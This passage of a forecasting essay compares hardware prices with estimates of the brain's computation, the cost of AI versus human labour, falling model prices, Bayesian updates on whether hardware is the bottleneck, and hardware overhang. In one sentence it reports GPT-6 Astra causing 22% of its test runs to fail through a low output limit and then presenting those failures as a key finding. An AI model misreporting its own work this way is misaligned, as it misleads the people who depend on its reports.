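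The price also depends on the size of the graph. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks machines by energy efficiency, one server in Changsha reached 1.8 × 10¹² TEPS on 83 watts. Ten such servers would match the low estimate for the brain, and a budget of $2.6 million allows $260,000 for each. But that test's graph had only about a billion edges, so it fitted inside one server and no data had to cross a network. The brain has at least 180 trillion synapses, and even the record run's graph had only 35 trillion edges. If most of the brain's signals stay within small regions, a computer could keep most of its traffic inside single servers, and the lower price would be the better guide.

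### Why the two measures disagree

Chips have improved much more at arithmetic than at communication. The leading supercomputers of 2015 performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, whereas the record cluster peaks at about 20,000. Some of that increase comes from comparing 16-bit with 64-bit arithmetic, but the newer FLOP/s prices also use 16-bit speed. A rented cluster that matches the brain in TEPS offers 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, far more than most estimates of what the brain needs.

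As AI Impacts notes, FLOP/s and TEPS measure different abilities of the same hardware, arithmetic and communication, so a buyer doesn't pay for them separately. If a program needs both, the scarcer one determines the price. At 2026 prices, that is communication for any program that moves information around as a brain does. Most AI software doesn't work that way. Language models mainly multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, whereas the TEPS benchmark follows irregular links that are hard to predict. The price of arithmetic is therefore the better guide for software like language models.

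The disagreement also weakens the recalculation of AI Impacts' formula, because H depends on the 2015 ratio between FLOP/s and TEPS. Using the record cluster's ratio with the same TEPS count would make H about 36 times higher and, at 49% growth, move the dates nine years later. Someone who accepts the range from 2018 to 2026 therefore needs other evidence that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's mechanistic range gives some support, since it reaches 10¹⁷, but it also allows much lower figures.

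### A forecast that puts affordable hardware decades away

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all human work at human cost will arrive by 2043. They multiply ten probabilities to get this figure, and the lowest is the 16% chance that running costs will be below $25 an hour by then.

Their brain estimate starts from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They multiply this by about 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, because Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real cell. They then multiply by about 100, because a neuron can fire 100 times a second and they count each of those opportunities, whether or not the neuron fires. They argue that counting only the spikes is like judging the size of a file by counting only its ones. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

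The first correction mixes two units, because the starting figure counts synapses while the factor of 1,000 compares neurons. Beniaguev's network has hundreds of thousands of parameters and a real neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so comparing parameters with synapses gives a factor in the tens or hundreds. But Carlsmith's direct conversion of the same network also gives more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, so the error matters less than his doubt that the brain's tasks require such detail.

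Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the range of computation a human-level system might need into ten equally likely bands, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more. They then assigned probabilities to how much hardware would improve by 2043. They put the 2023 price of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at $25 an hour.

| Improvement in computation per dollar since 2023 | Probability | FLOP/s for $25 an hour | Chance that the system costs less than $25 |
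|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10¹⁶ | about 0% |
| 10 times | 50% | 10¹⁷ | 10% |
| 100 times | 40% | 10¹⁸ | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 10¹⁹ | 30% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% | 10²⁰ | 40% |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding up the results gives 16%. Combinations that cost exactly $25 count as too expensive, and including them would raise the total to about 25%. The strict rule is somewhat justified because the $25 also has to cover training and, in physical jobs, a robot.

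Each tenfold improvement in hardware adds only ten percentage points to the chance. Even if a thousandfold improvement were certain, the chance would be 30%. The forecast is therefore pessimistic mainly because of its high estimate of the computation a system would need, and less because of its estimate of hardware progress.

#### How the inputs compare with 2026 prices

The forecast assumed that an H100 delivers 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour. That price was optimistic, since the lowest cloud price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found in May 2023 was $4.76. In October 2026, the rent was $2.74, still above the price they assumed. Switching to the newer B200 doesn't help, because it provided less peak arithmetic per dollar of rent than the H100.

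Computation per dollar of purchase price has improved faster than the forecast assumed, which is slight evidence against it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated an improvement of about 27% a year, based on the step from the A100 to the H100. A dollar bought no more transistors with the H100 than with the A100, so the whole gain came from more operations per transistor, which they expected to become harder to achieve. At their rate, price-performance would have risen 1.9-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch AI's data show a 2.5-fold rise. Growth of 49% a year for 15 years would multiply price-performance by about 400, compared with 38 at their rate. Even then, the chance of a cheap enough system would be between 20% and 30% according to their table.

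They worried more about energy. A system that needs 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million H100s, which by their figures would use $100,000 of electricity an hour. Based on its published speed and power, a Vera Rubin rack does about four times as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as an H100 server, if both makers' figures count operations the same way. This gain is larger than they expected, and larger than the 1.8-fold improvement from the A100 to the H100, but the electricity would still cost about $24,000 an hour, almost a thousand times their limit.

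A lower estimate of the computing speed needed to match the brain changes the result far more than any of these prices. Replacing the ten equal bands with Carlsmith's probabilities, spread evenly as before, raises the chance that fast enough hardware will cost no more than $25 an hour by 2043 from 16% to about 67%, with all other inputs unchanged. At Carlsmith's central estimate, $25 an hour already bought ten times the necessary speed in 2023.

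The two sets of probabilities describe slightly different quantities. Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough with the right software, while the ten bands cover what real systems will need, including any waste in their programs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that early systems could be much less efficient than brains, which evolution has refined for a very long time. They think a system could also need less computation than a brain, since a program that answers a call centre's phones doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. In the notation of the combined condition, Carlsmith's figure is B and theirs is B/s. Someone who believes that the crossing has already happened can therefore still accept their 16% if they expect software to use computation much less efficiently than a brain does.

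## What AI systems now cost to do human work

Comparing the cost of running an AI system with a person's pay for the same task tests hardware directly, without an estimate of the brain's computing power. If the system does the task as well as the person and the hardware costs no more than that pay, then hardware is fast and cheap enough for the task.

When an AI system fails at a task, we learn much less about the hardware than when it succeeds, because a better program might succeed on the same chips. For example, companies were already renting H100s in early 2023, and those chips can now run programs that do work no program could do then.

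A success doesn't prove that the crossing has happened either. In the combined condition, M × P × s ≥ B, software with a very high efficiency s can succeed on hardware far slower than a brain, as a pocket calculator does at multiplication. A success shows that the hardware and software together can do one task well enough, which is what an employer pays for, even though a brain can do more.

### Counting digital workers

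In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI could do with the chips it had, counting only tasks that its model GPT-5 could perform. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that correspond to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day. The first estimate was based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day after allowing for idle circuits. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, at two FLOP per parameter, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could therefore produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate, based on usage, was similar. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message,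 and software that calls the model directly might add another 4 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

A person's working day is harder to express in tokens. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If one token of human thought is equivalent to one token from GPT-5, OpenAI's output would equal the thinking of 80 million workers. To avoid relying on that assumption, Epoch AI also used tests by METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

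Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The interval is wide partly because the exchange rate between human and machine tokens depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. The assumed speed of human thought also matters. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 600 words per minute. Using that speed would reduce the 80 million to about 50 million.

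OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because their jobs include tasks that GPT-5 can't do with any amount of computation. But the estimate can be used to calculate what the hardware costs, independent of the prices AI companies charge. Seven million people working eight hours a day do 56 million hours of work. The 480,000 chips run for a total of 11.5 million hours a day, so each chip does almost five hours of human work per hour. The table uses the H100's rental price in October 2026, $2.74 an hour.

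| Digital workers on 480,000 H100s | Human hours of work per chip-hour | Hardware rent per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (low end) | 0.28 | $9.90 |
| 7 million (median) | 4.9 | $0.56 |
| 300 million (high end) | 208 | $0.01 |

Even the low end is a tenth of the $100 human cost and well under $25. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, separately calculates that an H100 does two hours of expert work per hour, which comes to $1.37 per human hour at the same rent. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about the same in early 2023 as in October 2026. So more than two years before GPT-5 existed, hardware was already cheap enough for the tasks it can do.

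The brain estimate gives a much smaller workforce. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10²⁵ FLOP a day could run about 100,000 brains day and night. The 7 million figure is about 70 times larger, although Epoch AI puts the ratio at 500. Since the digital workers work eight-hour days, a fairer comparison has three of them share each brain's worth of hardware. That makes about 350,000 workers, one-twentieth of 7 million.

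Each of the 7 million workers uses about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s during an eight-hour day. At the low end of 400,000 workers, each uses about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both figures are below Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, which shows that some skilled work takes less computation than that. They are not estimates of the brain's own computation, because a programmer's brain also sees, moves and remembers, and GPT-5 may program by a method that needs less computation.

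### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI counted agents instead of tokens. An agent is a continuously running session of a model that carries out long tasks, such as the models behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts those shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

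Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a figure of 33 to 171 million agents running the best models at the same time. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

These are upper limits on what the hardware could do. Data centres may take longer to build than chips take to ship, and companies also need chips for training and experiments. An agent's hour can be worth much more or much less than a person's, because agents often work faster but the quality of their work varies.

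Li and Bye calculate that AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices. That works out to roughly $9 to $92 for an hour of an agent's work, depending on which revenue figure is paired with which number of agents. The whole range is below $100, but it is much closer to a human wage than the 56 cents of chip rent per human hour for GPT-5. Newer models may need more computation, and the price also has to cover their development and the seller's profit.

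### The falling price of a fixed result

Whatever an AI system can already do soon becomes much cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: a science exam (GPQA Diamond), a mathematics competition and a set of real software bugs. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token. They then fitted

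log (price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit (score) + β₂ × t,

where logit (score) = ln (score / (1 − score)) and t is time. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes if the score stays the same. They included only models that offered the best value when they came out, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software result is the least certain, with only 21 price points. Using whole benchmarks instead of single tokens matters, because newer models often charge less per token but use many more tokens.

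Epoch AI found an even faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

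Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and two years later they fall by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins. A reader of their summary raised the opposite problem, that AI companies sell at a loss and investors cover part of the cost. For both reasons, prices are a less direct guide to hardware than the chip-hours in the table above.

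#### How much of the decline comes from hardware

Hardware accounts for a small part of this. To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them, so a fall in price mostly reflects better technology. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found algorithmic progress of about a factor of 3 a year. This broad category includes better training data and training small models on the output of large ones.

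The computation that the average buyer got per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying this by 3 gives about 4.5 a year. Competition and other causes must account for the remaining factor, which is 1.1 to 2.2 for the total that Gundlach and colleagues found and 2.9 for Epoch AI's 13. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributes about a sixth of Epoch AI's decline, which agrees with Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of thought falls six times faster than the price of computation.

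Counting only arithmetic probably understates hardware's share of the gain. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on how fast chips move data, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. Some of the gain that looks algorithmic may therefore come from better memory and networks.

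In the combined condition, P × s therefore grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, while P alone grows by a factor of 1.49. At that combined rate, a system that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in about a year and a half, compared with almost six years from hardware progress alone. This applies only to work that some system can already do at a higher price.

### The rising cost of the newest models

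By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and generated more text while reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. That would pay a person for 30 hours at $100 an hour.

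The two trends are compatible because a new ability often first appears in an expensive model that reasons at length, and cheaper models reproduce it later. For a task that costs ten times a human's pay when AI first manages it, the cost will match that pay in about 17 months if prices fall by a factor of 5 a year, or in under 11 months if they fall by a factor of 13. AI can therefore fail the direct test on cost at first and pass it a year or two later with little change in hardware.

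The upward trend isn't steady either. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's most capable general model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than the version before it. The model is still too expensive for many tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which built its benchmark around fields such as chip design and finance where the best models are worth paying for.

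### The cost of a finished task

Published comparisons with human pay mostly leave out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the AI's work. Of the successful runs in METR's tests, more than 80% cost less than a tenth of what an engineer paid $143.61 an hour would have cost, according to a passage quoted in caseymilkweed's essay. The essay also quotes costs from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. An eight-hour attempt cost about $123 for an AI agent and about $1,855 for a human expert, or $15 an hour compared with $232. The results weren't necessarily equally good.

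This example uses an estimate of $100 for the full cost of an hour of a programmer's work. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 does an hour-long software task with 100,000 to 1 million output tokens, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million. At Fable 5.2's price, the same number of tokens costs $4 to $40. An agent also has to read files and its own earlier work, and those tokens add to the cost. The RE-Bench agents read about 29 million tokens in eight hours and wrote about 500,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would cost $252, or $32 an hour, with more than nine-tenths of it for reading. Storing text that the model has already read would reduce the cost, while longer reasoning would increase it.

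Now let a be the AI's cost per attempt, c the cost of checking the result, h the human's pay for the task, and p the chance that the result is good enough. If a person redoes every task that fails, the expected cost is

a + c + (1 − p) × h,

which is less than h only if a + c < p × h. Suppose a programmer needs 15 minutes to check an hour's worth of work, so that c is $25. The next table compares Fable 5.2 at $32 with a model that costs $3.

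| Chance that the result is good enough | Expected cost with a $32 model | Expected cost with a $3 model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $67 | $38 |
| 70% | $87 | $58 |
| 50% | $107 | $78 |
| 20% | $137 | $108 |

The cheap model's price, which covers hardware and everything else the provider charges for, makes up $3 of the total. Failures and checking account for the rest, so cheaper computation would hardly reduce the total. Employers also have to count the time spent explaining a task, which the formula omits.

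Some employers already spend sums of this size. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, or $37.50 an hour over an eight-hour day. The company pays for this on top of the engineers' salaries. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

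#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An AI system's chance of success on real jobs can be far lower than benchmarks suggest. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standard they apply to one another, where 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

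Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, which a manager would reject or send back. The models did better at programming and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read.

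Newer models did not change the conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

The result partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI fails will remain. Still, the remaining tasks are ordinary work for researchers and designers. When p is zero, the formula adds the full cost of using AI to the cost of the human work, unless repairing the AI's draft takes less time than starting afresh. At $32 for the model and $25 for checking, using AI saves money only if repairs take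 under 26 minutes instead of the original hour.

An AI system that misreads its own experiment is showing poor judgement. Nobody knows whether a bigger model on more chips would avoid that mistake, or whether a better-trained model of the same size would, so none of this is evidence that the hardware is inadequate.

### Work without a price yet

The direct test has so far mainly covered work that a person can do at a computer in hours or days. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, but only by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs, since computer tasks are only part of them.

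Learning on the job is another gap. An employee who has spent a year at a firm knows its customers and its unwritten rules, while benchmark tasks begin and end within a session. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but each reading uses tokens, and nobody has shown that notes can replace a year's experience. A system that changed its parameters as it learned could be much more expensive to run, because language models are cheap partly because many users share one copy of the parameters. A private copy of Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes and would need seven H100s, which together cost $19 an hour at October rents. That is affordable compared with an hourly wage of $100, but not with many lower wages. The cost would be far lower if each AI worker needed only a small set of changes to a shared copy. The price of continual learning therefore depends on the method, which researchers have not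 yet settled on.

Physical work needs a robot as well as a computer, and the computer has to respond in real time. A robot holding a cup that starts to slip can't wait while a data centre collects requests from hundreds of users to process together. Anthropic already charges twice as much to run its language model Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times normal speed, according to Mowshowitz. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to control a robot that can do a plumber's or a nurse's work. For those jobs, a forecaster still has only the brain estimate.

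## What a past crossing says about hardware as the bottleneck

A forecaster who learns that human-level hardware already exists could conclude that human-level AI will come sooner, because nobody has to wait for affordable hardware any more. The forecaster could also conclude that it will come later. If the hardware has been on sale for years and human-level AI still hasn't appeared, something else must be missing, and hardware price trends can't show when someone will find it.

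Grace (2015) concluded that an earlier crossing would tend to shorten AI timelines, but that knowing the crossing was well in the past might lengthen them. These conclusions are compatible because the effect depends on what someone previously expected. Someone who thought affordable hardware was 30 years away should expect AI sooner on learning that it is already here, while someone who thought it had only just arrived should expect AI later on learning that it arrived 20 years ago.

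Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computation puts the crossing in about 2009. Grace remarked that the robot revolution would have begun by 2015 if Moravec's estimate, its conversion to FLOP/s and the hardware prices were all right, and if hardware mattered much more than software. It had not, so at least one of these assumptions was false. The prices and the conversion would have to be wrong by a combined factor of more than 30 to explain the missing revolution. Otherwise, either the brain does more computation than Moravec thought, or hardware does not matter much more than software.

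AI Impacts weighed the two inferences in 2017. It concluded that the period in which the crossing was most likely was already well under way. If hardware mattered far more than software, human-level AI should therefore already exist or arrive within a few decades. AI Impacts took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence that hardware was not so important, but still thought that, on balance, its calculations were evidence for human-level AI coming sooner.

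### How far software can replace hardware

The absence of human-level AI is stronger evidence against hardware being the bottleneck if good software can replace a lot of hardware. In the board game Go, for example, the stronger program MoGo played as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024 (Grace 2015, *How AI timelines are estimated*). Chess programs reached human level well before computers matched the brain's computing power, because people wrote programs that play chess more efficiently than the brain does.

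Grace had no strong reason to think that engineers are better or worse than evolution at designing general intelligence. For someone undecided on that question, the crossing is the median date for human-level AI. How close to the crossing AI is likely to arrive depends on how much hardware better software can save. If even a great improvement in software saves only a little hardware, AI will arrive near the crossing whether its software is crude or refined, but if a small improvement saves a great deal of hardware, AI could arrive much earlier or later. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way and considered human-level AI only moderately more likely around the time of the crossing.

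In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reports that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. He illustrated their view with the honeybee. Computers have probably matched a bee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody can build a tiny robot that survives outdoors, finds its own energy and works with others to build a home. This looks like an earlier crossing, in which hardware matched a much smaller brain but AI with the same abilities did not follow. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a robot bee also needs a bee's body, and there is less financial incentive to replicate a bee's work than human work that pays $100 an hour. Estimates of the computing power of a bee's brain are also uncertain.

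### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two inferences combine. Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses equally likely: hardware determines when human-level AI arrives, hardware and software both do, or software does. The forecaster thinks the chance that human-level AI still doesn't exist ten years after the crossing is 0.1 if hardware determines the timing, 0.5 if both do, and 0.9 if software does.

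Ten years after a crossing that certainly happened, there is still no human-level AI. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to this outcome, then divide by the sum of the three products. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel:

hardware decides: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.07

both matter: 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33

software decides: 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60.

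The probability that hardware is the bottleneck has fallen from one in three to one in fifteen. To show how this affects timelines, the table gives the chance of human-level AI in the next ten years, given that it hasn't arrived yet. It assumes that the same chances apply again in every later decade. It also assumes that before the crossing, human-level AI is impossible unless software is the bottleneck, in which case it has the same 0.1 chance per decade as afterwards. The second assumption is a simplification, since very efficient software could make up for slow hardware.

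| Date of the crossing | Chance of human-level AI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| More than ten years from now | 3% |
| Today | 50% |
| Ten years ago | 29% |
| Twenty years ago | 20% |
| Thirty years ago | 16% |

The table shows both of Grace's inferences. The chance of AI in the next decade is much higher after the crossing than before it, then falls as more time passes without AI. But it doesn't fall below 10%, which is the chance if software is the bottleneck, so AI is still more likely in the next decade if the crossing happened long ago than if it is far in the future. AI Impacts similarly concludes that the uneventful years are evidence against hardware being the bottleneck, but not enough to cancel the effect of having the hardware.

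### When the crossing itself is in doubt

Nobody knows whether the crossing has happened. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it happened ten years ago and a 40% chance that it hasn't happened. These odds are close to what Carlsmith's probabilities imply for 2017, when $2.6 million bought V100 chips capable of 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The chance of seeing no human-level AI is now an average over the two cases. Without a crossing, it is 1 if hardware decides, 1 if both matter and 0.9 if software decides. The averages are

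hardware decides: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46

both matter: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

software decides: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90.

Dividing each by their sum, 2.06, gives 0.22, 0.34 and 0.44. The hypothesis that hardware decides holds up much better than before, because its supporters can now say that hardware never matched the brain per dollar.

The forecaster also has to become less confident about the crossing. Averaged over the three hypotheses, the chance of no human-level AI is 0.5 with a crossing and 0.97 without one, so the probability of a past crossing falls from 60% to

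0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.97) = 44%.

Hardware prices are documented, so most of this doubt has to apply to the brain estimate. The absence of human-level AI is therefore evidence that the brain's work takes more computation than the forecaster thought. With Carlsmith's probabilities, spread evenly between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP/s as before, a fall from about 60% to 44% moves the median brain estimate from 10¹⁵ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The exact size of this shift comes from invented numbers, but a forecaster who gives hardware any importance has to raise the estimate somewhat.

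The absence of human-level AI is evidence against a past crossing, but how strong it is depends on how much the forecaster thinks hardware matters. Someone certain that hardware determines when human-level AI arrives should lower the probability of a past crossing from 60% to 13%. Someone certain that hardware and software both matter should lower it to 43%. Someone certain that software determines the timing should leave it at 60%, because on that view human-level AI would probably be missing whether or not the crossing had happened. Low estimates of the brain's computing power are therefore hardest to defend for the forecasters who rely most on hardware, such as Moravec.

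Forecasters can't defend a hardware theory indefinitely by raising their estimate of the brain's computing power. If they raise it tenfold every few years because AI hasn't appeared, they are no longer basing it on neuroscience. The evidence on firing rates and energy use still favours estimates well below 10²¹, regardless of progress in AI.

Hardware could also be the bottleneck in training, which the crossing doesn't measure. According to an essay on another hardware forecast, *Biological Anchors*, training a system takes far more computation than running it. The essay gives this as the reason there is no human-level AI, even though a Japanese supercomputer already performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a brain may need only 10¹⁶.

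Ten years may also be too short a test. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument, made by several AI researchers and commentators, that cheap hardware will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades and that the software for broadly human-level AI will probably follow within two decades. The argument concludes that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. If the crossing happened in 2015, the two decades allowed for software end in 2035.

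### The gains since 2023

So far, the example has treated AI as either human-level or absent, which leaves out most of what has happened since 2023, when language models began to do a growing amount of paid computer work for less than a human wage. These gains came soon after the crossing implied by Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That much computing cost exactly $100 an hour at Grace's 2015 price, so on that estimate the crossing happened in 2015, 8 to 11 years before the gains.

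This timing fits some hypotheses better than others. If software is the bottleneck, the important discoveries could have come long before the crossing or long after it. Suppose they were equally likely to fall in any of five decades. The chance of rapid gains in the decade after the crossing is then 0.2. The example assumes that this chance is 0.8 if hardware is the bottleneck and 0.6 if both matter. If there was no crossing, it assumes a chance of 0.1 if hardware is the bottleneck, 0.3 if both matter and still 0.2 if software is. The table adds these numbers, which are invented like the earlier ones, to the example.

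| What the forecaster takes into account | Hardware decides | Both matter | Software decides | Past crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain crossing, no human-level AI | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 100% |
| The same, with rapid gains | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 100% |
| 60% chance of a crossing, no human-level AI | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 44% |
| The same, with rapid gains | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 59% |

The rapid gains undo much of the earlier update. "Both matter" becomes the most likely hypothesis, and the probability of a past crossing returns almost to where it started. The view that hardware decides doesn't recover, even when the crossing is in doubt. The best way to reconcile that view with the absence of human-level AI was to suppose that hardware hadn't yet matched the brain, and the gains make that harder to believe.

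How closely the crossing matches the recent AI gains in timing depends on the brain estimate. On Grace's assumed trend, the crossing falls in the decade before 2023 only for estimates between about 3 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate puts it in 2009, and an estimate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s puts it in 2035. A forecaster who picks 10¹⁵ because it fits the recent gains can't then count the fit as evidence that hardware caused them.

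#### Coincidence or cause

There is a good case that cheap hardware helped to cause the gains. In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that faster computers make AI better. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) reports that they found a weak link in many fields, but that hardware had allowed some striking improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. It had also let researchers use larger datasets and search for new algorithms automatically. Text processing and large datasets are central to the language models behind the recent gains.

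But Sandberg also reported that software improvements often seemed to raise performance more than hardware improvements did. Computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. This is hard to reconcile with the view that hardware is the bottleneck, unless AI barely improves until computers come close to the brain's speed.

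Muehlhauser pointed out in 2015 that credit for the then-recent progress in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is hard to divide. People often attributed it to how well certain learning algorithms suited graphics chips. The algorithms would have been too slow to be useful without these chips, which would have remained video game hardware if the algorithms hadn't existed. In the notation of the combined condition, P and s rose together, and each increase made the other more valuable.

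Increased investment is another possible cause. Muehlhauser cites Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, who observed that several applications of AI had become good enough to sell, so even small improvements were worth large sums. This attracted more investment, which led to further improvements. Russell thought that industry had probably invested more in AI in the preceding five years than governments had since the field began. Companies that spend a hundred times more can use a hundred times more hardware even if its price doesn't fall, whereas the crossing depends only on how much hardware one human wage will buy.

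None of these causes requires anything special to happen when hardware matches a brain. A laboratory that can afford ten times as much computation can train a larger network and test more ideas, whether its old machine matched a hundredth of a brain or a hundred brains. Hardware was probably a cause of the gains since 2023, but the crossing may be just a point on a smooth curve that happened to fall around the same time. If so, knowing its exact date adds little to what forecasters can learn from the amount of computation AI developers use.

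Software has clearly mattered too. Since the crossing, it has done more than cheaper hardware to lower the price of a fixed AI result. Together with the timing, this favours the view that hardware and software both matter over the view that only one does.

### Hardware overhang

If human-level software arrives long after the crossing, much more hardware will be available than it needs. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. Many such systems would then probably exist soon after the first one. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be expensive and such systems will remain rare for some time.

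The size of an overhang follows from the price trend. The next table shows how many copies of software as efficient as the brain can run for the cost of one human, depending on how many years after the crossing the software appears.

| Years from the crossing to the software | Copies at 49% growth a year | Copies if price-performance doubles every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
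| 10 | 54 | 17 |
| 20 | 2,900 | 280 |
| 30 | 160,000 | 4,700 |

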